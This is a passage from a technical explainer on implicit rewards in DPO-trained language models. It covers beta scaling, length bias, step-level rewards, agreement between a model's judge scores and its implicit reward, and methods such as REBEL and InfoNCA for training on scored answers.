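With raw scores out of 100 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes A practically every time. A's implicit reward is then 0.139, B's and C's are −4.861, and D's is −34.861. B and C are 5 below A, and D is 35 below A, the same gaps as between the raw scores.

With $\beta=10$, which restores the original policy, the implicit rewards are 5.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −29.2. These are 100 times the values in the table, although the probabilities are the same. The size of an implicit reward therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its $\beta$.

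A developer using reinforcement learning can pick any unit for the reward and adjust $\beta$ to match. Preference training is stricter, because the labels fix the unit. In the Bradley-Terry model a reward gap is the log odds that one answer beats the other:

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. Judge scores aren't in this unit. Read as a Bradley-Terry reward, the rescaled gap of 0.35 between A and D means that people would prefer A only 59% of the time, which seems too low for a 95 against a 60. The raw gap of 35 puts D's chance of winning below one in a quadrillion, which is absurd.

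If people preferred A to D 95% of the time, the right gap would be 2.94, or 8.4 times the rescaled gap. If they preferred A to B 55% of the time, the right gap would be 0.20, or 4 times the rescaled gap. A single multiplier can't correct both gaps, so converting scores into preference probabilities requires some real comparisons.

*iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the log odds directly. Several annotators, human or AI, compare the policy's answers in pairs, and an algorithm turns their votes into a strength $w$ for each answer. Training then fits the gap in implicit reward between the strongest and weakest answers to $\log(w_s/w_l)$. (One formula in the paper has $\log\frac{w_s}{w_s+w_l}$ instead, which is the log of the probability and can never be positive.) In a simple two-way vote, the target is 2.2 if nine out of ten annotators prefer an answer and infinite if all ten do, so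 anyone using log odds as targets needs a rule for unanimous votes.

Once the labels have fixed the reward gap, $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to produce it. A 73% preference needs a gap of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the log ratios of the two answers must differ by 10, so the ratio of their probabilities must become about 22,000 times what it is under the reference policy. With $\beta=1$, it must become only 2.7 times as large.

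### A bound that training doesn't respect

If the reward is a score between 0 and 1, the exact optimum does confine the implicit reward. $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Subtracting one number between 0 and 1 from another gives a result between −1 and 1:

$$-1\le r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)\le 1.$$

For any other range, the best policy's implicit reward can be no further from zero than the width of the range. With $\beta=0.1$ and scores from 0 to 1, the best policy can make an answer at most about 22,000 times more or less probable than the reference policy does. The implicit reward also has a ceiling because no probability can exceed one. In our example the ceiling is $0.1\times\log 4$, or 0.139, but for a long answer with a tiny reference probability it is too high to matter.

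A trained model's implicit reward has no such bound. DPO trains on which answer won, not on scores, so its loss doesn't define the ends of a range. If A beats D in every label, the loss is 0.313 when their implicit rewards differ by 1 and 0.007 when they differ by 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stops growing because training ends, the learning rate is low, or other examples affect the same weights. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with very different ranges, so an implicit reward of 3 isn't high or low in itself.

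Rescaling implicit rewards to 0–1 using the smallest and largest values in a batch doesn't recover the original scores. The result would depend on which answers were in the batch, and each prompt's constant would still be missing.

### Adding up over tokens

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

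Here $y_t$ is token $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed that, at the exact optimum, each term equals the reward for that token, if any, plus the change in how well the rest of the answer can go. They illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job interview, changing the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO-trained model's token rewards changed clearly at both errors and barely elsewhere. A few hand-made examples are weak evidence of how often this works.

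At the exact optimum, an answer's length does not itself affect its implicit reward. The reward, summed over tokens, must equal the score minus the prompt's constant, so a 10-token answer and a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt have the same implicit reward if they have the same score. The long answer's per-token log ratios are closer to zero on average.

In trained models, though, small shifts in token probability add up over the length of an answer. Suppose the policy makes every token about 1% more probable than the reference policy does. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward is then 0.1 for a 100-token answer, 1.0 for 1,000 tokens and 2.0 for 2,000 tokens, which is past the bound. If every token is about 1% less probable instead, the rewards are negative and about the same size. Yang and colleagues argue that this effect of length makes the implicit reward unreliable for choosing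 between solutions to reasoning problems, where wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones.

In practice the bias often favours long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a model's implicit rewards to pick winners and losers among newly written answers, and the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter. The sum may not be the only cause, since people's preference labels also tend to favour longer answers. Testing on preference data like the training set can miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on such data, but substantially on the trained policy's own answers.

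One remedy is to divide the summed log ratio by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, trains with this average and sets $\beta$ to 5. For a 200-token answer, that is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.025 on the sum, so it scales the reward less than a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the sum would. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses separate coefficients for the average and the sum, because one is a reward per token and the other a reward per answer.

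Dividing an implicit reward by the answer's length can put answers in the wrong order, because the prompt's constant no longer cancels when the lengths differ. Suppose A has 400 tokens and B has 50. At the exact optimum, their implicit rewards are 0.058 and 0.008, which correctly ranks A first. Their averages per token are 0.00014 and 0.00016, which ranks B first. Scoring should therefore use the average if the model was trained on the average, but dividing by length may worsen the rankings from a model trained on the sum.

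The evidence for length normalisation in DPO is mixed. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-training method without a reference policy, also tested normalisation in ordinary DPO and found a significant improvement in only one setting, where the training data strongly favoured long answers. It makes sense to measure the length bias first and normalise only if there is one.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

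Because the implicit reward is a sum, it can also score part of an answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, and training one usually requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, trained a model using only labels for whole solutions and computed each step's reward by summing $\beta$ times the log ratios within that step.

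Their justification is an identity for the running total up to token $t$:

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\;\Big|\;y_{\le t}\Big].$$

The average on the right is over the ways the reference policy might finish the solution from that point. Suppose it reaches an implicit reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The running total is then 0.93 with $\beta=0.1$, 0.62 with $\beta=1$ and 0.51 with $\beta=10$. As $\beta$ grows, the total falls from near the reward of the best possible ending toward the plain average.

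They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They then used the resulting models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three different language models, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. The version trained with DPO chose correctly 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling ways to finish the solution. Math-Shepherd also needed 38.8 times as much computation as a version trained directly on correct and incorrect labels, which reached 48.4%.

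A good part of this success may not come from the implicit reward. A single random solution would have been correct 39.1% of the time, and using the untrained Llama model's own token probabilities, without a reference policy, already raised this to 45.8%, more than half of the total gain. A model also doesn't have to be a good policy to give useful implicit rewards. The model that gave the best rewards became much worse at solving problems itself, with its accuracy falling from 45.2% to 25.8%.

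A deeper problem is that training doesn't determine the step rewards. The identity holds for any two language models, good or bad, and describes the model's own implicit rewards for all possible endings, but training checks only a handful of complete solutions. If a two-step solution should total 0.6, step rewards of 0.3 and 0.3 fit as well as 1.0 and −0.4. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* and train the average log ratio at every point in a solution to predict whether the final answer is correct.

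With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, their change raised the $F_1$ score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning steps, from 25.4 to 39.1. Accuracy at choosing among whole solutions rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. This fits the objection well, since the older method trained the totals but left the individual steps largely unconstrained. Step rewards from a model trained only on whole answers are worth testing before anyone uses them to locate mistakes.

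### Which comparisons are valid

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Two answers to the same prompt, with the same policy, reference policy and $\beta$ | Which answer the model ranks higher, and by how much. If the lengths differ a lot, check for length bias. |
| The gap between two answers on one prompt, and a gap on another prompt | Which preference is stronger, because each constant cancels within its own prompt. |
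| One answer's implicit reward, and that of an answer to another prompt | Nothing about which is better. |
| An implicit reward, and zero or a pass mark | For zero, whether the answer has become more probable than under the reference policy. For any other mark, by how much. |
| The same answer under two policies with the same reference policy and $\beta$ | Which policy is more likely to write it. |
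| Gaps from models with a different $\beta$ or reference policy | In theory the same preferences give the same gaps, if each log ratio includes its own $\beta$. Trained models may not agree. |
| An implicit reward and a judge score | Whether they put the answers to one prompt in the same order. Comparing gaps also requires a common unit. |

Subtracting each prompt's average from both implicit rewards and judge scores allows a fair comparison over a whole dataset. The two can still differ on which answer is better. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a model for which they did so in about half of all pairs.

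## Whether a model's implicit reward agrees with its own judgements

We can rank two answers with a DPO-trained model either by having it score each one as an LLM judge or by computing its implicit reward for each. If the training labels came from the model's own judge scores, the two rankings should match, and at the exact optimum for those scores they would match on every pair. The few tests on real models have found far less agreement.

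### Running the comparison

The comparison needs the trained model, its reference policy, and several answers to each prompt. The trained model scores each answer using a judge prompt. The implicit reward is calculated from the difference between the answer's log probabilities under the two models, without the judge prompt. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, we check whether the score and the implicit reward rank the same answer higher. Answers to different prompts can't be compared this way, because the implicit reward leaves out a constant that depends on the prompt.

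Answers A, B, C and D from the earlier example have judge scores of 95, 90, 90 and 60. B and C tie, which leaves five pairs to compare. If the trained model's implicit rewards are 0.4, 0.9, −0.1 and −0.6, the two rankings disagree only on A and B, so they agree on 80% of the pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%.

Changing the reference policy can reverse which of two answers has the higher implicit reward, even when the trained model stays the same. If the trained model is three times as likely to write A as B, and the reference policy is twice as likely to, A has the higher implicit reward. If the reference policy is instead four times as likely to write A as B, B has the higher implicit reward. Reports of an agreement rate should therefore state the reference policy as well as the number of ties.

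### Half the pairs in disagreement

Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on a self-rewarding model, which writes answers, scores them itself and trains on the results. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 6,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 examples of judging, then trained it for three rounds. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and scored them out of 5, and DPO trained it on pairs chosen by those scores. This is how often the judge and the implicit reward disagreed:

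| Round | Pairs the model had trained on | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two random choices would also disagree half the time. If each figure comes from about 4,000 pairs, most would fall between 48.5% and 51.5% by chance alone. Only the two third-round figures fall outside that range, one above it and one below.

The result for the trained pairs is more surprising, because DPO had just pushed the implicit reward towards the labels on those pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the labels were inaccurate. The implicit reward should stay close to the labels it learned from, so a disagreement on trained pairs mostly means that the current judge disagrees with the previous round's judge, perhaps because the current one is better. The second is that the judge hadn't improved as hoped, because nothing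 in the training taught it to judge better.

The second explanation seems more likely. A judge that started out decent and got better would still repeat most of its old verdicts. This one was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs to which it gave different scores, which is no better than guessing. If two rankings are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

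$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

of the pairs. When $p$ is 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever $q$ is. So the result may not reveal two conflicting sets of preferences at all, just a judge that can't judge. Even two useful rankings can agree surprisingly rarely. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, they agree on only 54% of pairs.

The choice of reference policy may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues computed the implicit reward against the original Mistral-7B, whereas DPO in each round started from the previous round's model. Their implicit reward therefore includes the effects of all the earlier fine-tuning and won't necessarily match the latest labels closely.

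### Training the two to agree

To fix this, they trained the model to make its implicit reward and its own judgements agree. For each unlabelled pair, the model computes one preference probability from its implicit reward and another by comparing the answers directly, averaged over two judge prompts and both answer orders. If either probability is above 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. DPO then trains only on pairs where the two rankings agree.

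These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length:

| Source of the preference labels | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judge scores | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| An external reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Judge and implicit reward, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The last row shows a big improvement, but agreement explains only part of it. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the final round without the extra loss, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, and without the filter for agreement it rose to 22.4%. Removing either part therefore left more than half of that round's gain. The method also replaced a single pointwise score with four pairwise comparisons, which may be a better way to judge answers.

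All these results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B also improved, from 22.1% to 35.0%. A larger model that judges answers competently might not have the original problem.

### Implicit rewards as labels

The second row of the table suggests that the implicit reward was the better of Mistral's two labellers. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found the same in *CREAM* with two Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. Labels from prompted judging lowered the models' average accuracy on science, common-sense and maths questions in the first round of preference training. *CREAM* attributes this to small models' limited ability to follow judging instructions.

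Labels from the implicit reward weren't reliable either, although they were better than a 7B judge's. After two rounds, Llama-3's average had barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.7%, and Llama-2's had dropped from 49.4% to 40.1%.

*CREAM* measures consistency by whether the implicit rewards of two successive models agree, and doesn't compare the implicit reward with the judge on the same pairs. For Llama-3, the two implicit rewards ordered only 39% of pairs the same way after the first round of preference training, and 46% after the second. The implicit reward was apparently too unstable to treat as the model's settled judgement, so it is slightly unclear what agreement between it and the judge would mean.

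Wang, He and colleagues used this consistency rate to soften the labels. At a rate of 0.73, for example, the loss weights the original label by 0.73 and its reverse by 0.27. This raised agreement between successive Llama-3 models to 92% and average accuracy to 83.4%, slightly above the 82.1% from an external reward model. However, the implicit reward ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly.

### Newer models

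There seems to be no published repeat of the Mistral comparison on a large, recent model. The closest test is in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), which compared a policy's implicit reward with the verdicts of a separate model, GPT-5.2, on pairs of the policy's own answers. Agreement ranged from 54.4% to 60.3% during training, and every 95% interval was above 50%. GPT-5.2 is presumably a much better judge than Mistral-7B, so a weak judge is a less likely explanation for the low agreement here. *Ultra-DPO* treats the implicit reward as a weak extra signal and gives it a weight of only 0.03 in training.

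*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) shows that a policy trained on a weak judge's labels can fail to learn any ranking. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, judged its own solutions. The average within-question rank correlation between its scores and those of a much larger Qwen3 judge was 0.15 on arithmetic sums and −0.20 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. During DPO on the small model's GSM8K labels, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected solutions stayed near zero, whereas it grew steadily with the larger judge's labels. The small judge's labels probably contained too little pattern for the policy to learn, in which case its implicit reward could not have come to match its judgements.

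### Why surface wording matters more to implicit rewards

Even if a model judges answers well, its implicit reward may still disagree with its judgements. A judge score comes from one prediction made after the model has read the whole answer, whereas an implicit reward adds up changes in probability at every token. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in an answer.

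They compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained from the same starting model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model applies its added output layer to a hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that represents everything the model has read. If only that layer changes, one update on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the reward of a new answer $y$ in proportion to

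$$h_y\cdot(h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}).$$

The reward goes up if the new answer's hidden state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. A paraphrase of the preferred answer usually has a similar hidden state, so its reward goes up too, even if it shares no words with the original.

In the corresponding formula for the implicit reward, each pair of tokens has an extra coefficient that depends on whether the tokens are the same. If they differ but would both fit in the same place, the coefficient can be negative. Training on the preferred answer can then lower the reward of a paraphrase of that answer.

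An example with one-word answers shows part of the problem. Suppose a model answers a question "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 40%, "Sure" 10% and "Never" 10%. We train it to prefer "Yes" to "No", changing only its output layer. This raises the logit of "Yes" (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and lowers the logit of "No", but leaves the logits of "Sure" and "Never" unchanged. If the two shifts are +2 and −2, the probabilities become 92% for "Yes", 2% for "No", and 3% each for "Sure" and "Never". With $\beta=0.1$, "Sure" and "Never" both get an implicit reward of −0.12, so training on "Yes" and "No" hasn't taught the model which of these other two words is better.

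Razin and colleagues prove the general version of this for one-token answers when the hidden states are fixed. In that setting, the implicit reward does no better than chance on pairs of unseen tokens, however long training lasts, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its hidden states represent meaning well. Real training changes the hidden states and uses longer answers, so the proof identifies a mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters in practice.

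### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Their simplest experiment used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained four small models. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the order of the paraphrases. On such paraphrases, a judge that understood the answers would disagree with the implicit reward almost every time.

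They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data, either general chat (UltraFeedback) or maths (RewardMATH):

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
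| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better on paraphrased and translated chat, but they lost more accuracy than the implicit rewards (8.7 points against 4.4). The implicit rewards were already well behind on the original answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this to a change of wording, as the held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different tokens. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results weaker evidence for their theory than the controlled experiment. The drop to 51.5% on other maths problems is more striking, although those problems came from a separate benchmark and may differ in more than wording.

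The third row shows the opposite result, with the implicit rewards 10 points ahead on maths and code after training on chat. The theory predicts no particular advantage for explicit models when the subject changes, but it doesn't explain why they do so much worse. Other factors must be involved, as the paper acknowledges.

The test most relevant to agreement with a judge used reward models whose score is the probability of "yes", since these take an answer as input and then output a verdict. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for these models. But they were trained on preference pairs, so an ordinary chat model with a judge prompt might behave differently.

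In an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that implicit rewards transfer badly. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others. On held-out data from the training set, the explicit reward model beat the implicit reward in about half of the comparisons (52%). On the other datasets it won more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

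The two papers report different results. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no gap between explicit and implicit rewards, while Razin and colleagues found a 10-point gap for chat. Lin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models did better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, but Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did better when they moved from chat to maths and code. Differences in datasets and training settings may explain the disagreement. These results don't justify assuming that either kind of reward will do better on every new task.

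The gap seems to matter for training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, choosing the pairs with either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Implicit reward also scored lower on a later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026). The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, against 61.9 to 70.0 for four explicit reward models. Those models had different training data, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type.

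### Ranking answers the model can't write

Another possible explanation for poor implicit rewards is that DPO trains the model by raising the probability of good answers. Perhaps a model must therefore learn to write good answers before its implicit reward can recognise them, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs containing one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. The model produced no valid routes when it generated its own, even for the networks it had trained on.

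An implicit reward measures a change in probability, so a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank perfectly and still produce one less than once in 40 million attempts.

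A model's implicit reward doesn't show what the model would write, and a mismatch between that reward and the scores the model gives as a judge isn't evidence of a hidden preference that differs from its stated one.

### Rewards in models without preference training

An implicit reward needs a reference policy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, even without preference data. Later papers call this an endogenous reward.

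The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions, one per token. It assumes that whoever wrote the training text was choosing tokens to earn some unknown reward, with a little randomness, and that the model's logits measure how much total reward each choice leads to. Leaving out the temperature and the discount factor, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include in *LC-ERD*, let $\ell(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$ after text $s$. The value of having reached $s$ is then

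$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)},$$

and the log probability of a token is $\ell(s,a)-V(s)$. Each logit should also equal the token's own reward plus the value of the text it leads to. Combining the two gives the reward for token $y_t$ after text $s_t$:

$$r_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

When we add up the rewards over a complete answer, the values in the middle cancel. If nothing more can be earned after the last token, the total is

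$$\sum_t r_t=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. In this simplified form, the endogenous reward therefore ranks whole answers by how probable the model finds them. Dividing it among the tokens is less well founded. Adding a constant to every logit at one point in the text leaves the model's predictions unchanged but moves reward from one token to its neighbour, and ordinary training doesn't determine that constant.

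Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list the main assumptions: near-optimal expert demonstrations and a token-by-token decision process with deterministic transitions. The second is harmless, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The first is implausible for internet text, because people wrote it with many different aims and often wrote badly. Where that assumption fails, the recovered "reward" mostly measures how typical the text is. Chen and colleagues raise this objection for reasoning problems, where a common-sounding step may be wrong.

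In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show that when a model is trained with its own log probabilities as the reward, the best policy is always to write the most likely word, unless there is a penalty or some other restraint. They call this triviality bias. For example, if three possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that keeps these probabilities earns an average reward of −1.03, while one that always writes the first word earns −0.69. In their writing experiments, this bias pushed the model towards predictable, formulaic text.

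The uncorrected reward still raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's scores on eight of nine writing measures, and raised a related maths model's average over six maths benchmarks from 44.1 to 48.9. Adding a correction raised the maths average to 50.2 and improved all nine writing scores. The correction rewards words to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the original model does, and gives less weight to words that were already very likely. It is essentially an implicit reward for each token, with the original model as the reference policy.

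None of this tests whether a model's log probabilities match its judgements. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves guarantees for self-rewarding training, but it defines the model's judgement of an answer as the answer's log probability. The two agree by definition in that paper, so the guarantees don't cover a model that scores answers with a judge prompt.

### What agreement is evidence of

If a model's judge scores supplied its training labels, agreement between those scores and its implicit reward on new answers shows that the policy has learned the judge's ranking and generalised it. It doesn't show that the ranking is right. A judge that favours long answers will label them as preferred, and DPO will then train the implicit reward to favour them too.

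Agreement is better evidence of quality when the two rankings make different mistakes. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 60% and 70% and independent errors, the rankings agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. Keeping only these pairs would discard almost half the data and raise accuracy 8 points above that of the better ranking alone. If the rankings made the same mistakes, discarding pairs would raise accuracy much less. Zhou and colleagues found higher accuracy on RewardBench pairs where Mistral's judge and implicit reward agreed, which suggests that their errors were at least partly independent.

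Training a model's implicit reward and its own judgements to agree can cost them some of their independence, since the extra loss can spread a confident mistake from one to the other. Checking for this requires labels from outside the model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the agreed pairs, measured against such labels, kept improving for the instruction-tuned model, so the risk didn't outweigh the benefits over three rounds.

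Outside labels are also the only way to tell which ranking is wrong when the judge and the implicit reward disagree. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that models performed better when their implicit rewards fitted existing preference labels more closely. With a few hundred human-labelled pairs of answers, similar in length within each pair, a developer could measure the accuracy of the judge and the implicit reward separately. Running the judge more than once would also show how consistent it is. If its preference changes between runs on 30% of pairs, that inconsistency could explain much of a 35% disagreement with the implicit reward.

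## Turning scores into training data for a policy

Once a judge has scored some answers, a developer can train a policy on them without reinforcement learning. The main decision is how much of the information in the scores to use. The simplest method uses only which of two answers scored higher. Others use the gap between two scores, the scores of several answers, or an answer's rank among answers the reference policy would write. Using more information doesn't reliably give a better policy, partly because some of it is noise.

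Answers A, B, C and D still have scores of 95, 90, 90 and 60, and the reference policy writes each 25% of the time. With rescaled scores and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes A 45% of the time, B and C 27% each, and D 1%. A method that used the scores fully would reproduce those percentages.

### Preference pairs

The four answers make six pairs. A beats the other three, B and C both beat D, and B ties with C. DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so the developer has to drop the tied pair or pick a winner at random. Dropping it is safer, since a random label trains the policy to prefer one of two answers with the same score.

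The other five pairs all get the same kind of label, even though A beats B by 5 points and D by 35. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for both of these pairs and keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows. If A wins every comparison, nothing in the loss stops the policy from moving towards always writing A, so the 45% is lost.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an early experiment on a model that scores its own answers, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) turned the scores into preference pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 ordinary instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. Under the judge prompt, an answer could earn up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. For every new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times. The answer with the highest average became the winner and the one with the lowest became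 the loser, unless the two averages were equal.

For our four answers, this gives a single pair, A over D. B and C drop out of the training data, along with the evidence that they are nearly as good as A. Averaging three scores reduces ties, because a whole-number score from 0 to 5 has only six possible values, while the average of three has 16. Ties were a risk, since so many answers scored 4 in the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues removed some examples with that score.

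They trained with DPO on 3,964 pairs, then had the new model write and score answers to make another 6,942 pairs for a second round. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model didn't improve at maths or logical reasoning, and the win rates aren't adjusted for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. The model also became a better judge, unlike the smaller Mistral model that Zhou and colleagues trained in a similar way. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding training soon stops helping because it mostly improves the answers and not the judging, so it adds a step in which the model also evaluates its own judgements.

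A small change to DPO can bring back some of the gap between scores. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form, which subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the gap in implicit reward:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

If $\gamma$ is the gap in rescaled scores, the pair A over D gets about 14% more weight in the first update than the pair A over B. The loss still falls after the policy has passed the margin, so training keeps pushing the answers further apart.

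### Score differences

The best policy's implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the scores do, so a developer can train the policy to match the differences directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this with a squared loss:

$$\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt.

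The target for A and B is 0.05, which makes A 1.65 times as probable as B. The target for A and D is 0.35, which makes A 33 times as probable as D. If training overshoots either target, the loss pulls the policy back. The tie between B and C is now useful too, because it gives a target of 0. Three pairs that connect all four answers, such as A with each of the others, are enough to recover the probabilities of 45%, 27%, 27% and 1%.

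REBEL normally runs in rounds, each using the latest policy as its reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues show that $N$ rounds at one $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single round at $\beta/N$. Two rounds at 0.1 would therefore raise A's share from 45% to 58% with the same scores.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL beat DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to write summaries. The rewards came from a learned reward model. If an LLM judge supplies them instead, REBEL relies on the points of the judge's scale being evenly spaced and on a $\beta$ that suits the scale, and any error in a score becomes an error in the target.

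iREPO, from Le and colleagues, avoids the problem of spacing because its targets are log odds from annotators' votes. If A has a 95% chance of beating D, the target is 2.94 instead of 0.35. At $\beta=0.1$, A would have to become about six trillion times as probable as D, so a $\beta$ that suits rescaled scores can be far too small for log odds.

A difference loss can also use the policy's own log probabilities instead of judge scores, as *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does. Our four answers are equally probable, so every difference would be 0 and the policy would stay the same, even if some answers were better than others.

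### Several scores at once

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train on all the scored answers to a prompt together. Their first method, InfoNCA, turns $K$ scores into soft labels that sum to one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

The policy's implicit rewards go through the same kind of formula, without the $\alpha$, and a cross-entropy loss pulls the result towards the labels. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how much the gaps matter:

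| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 19.5% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the highest-scoring answer gets the whole label. With two answers, this is exactly DPO. If two answers tie for the highest score, they share the label equally.

The temperatures are easy to set badly because the implicit reward still contains $\beta$, so at the optimum the product $\alpha\beta$ replaces the $\beta$ of the original objective. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the policy writes A 45% of the time, as intended, but with both at 0.1 it writes A 99% of the time.

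InfoNCA constrains only the relative probabilities of the sampled answers. In practice, all of them could become less probable while answers outside the sample gain, and the loss could still be at its minimum. The second method, NCA, gives each answer a target of its own, using the loss

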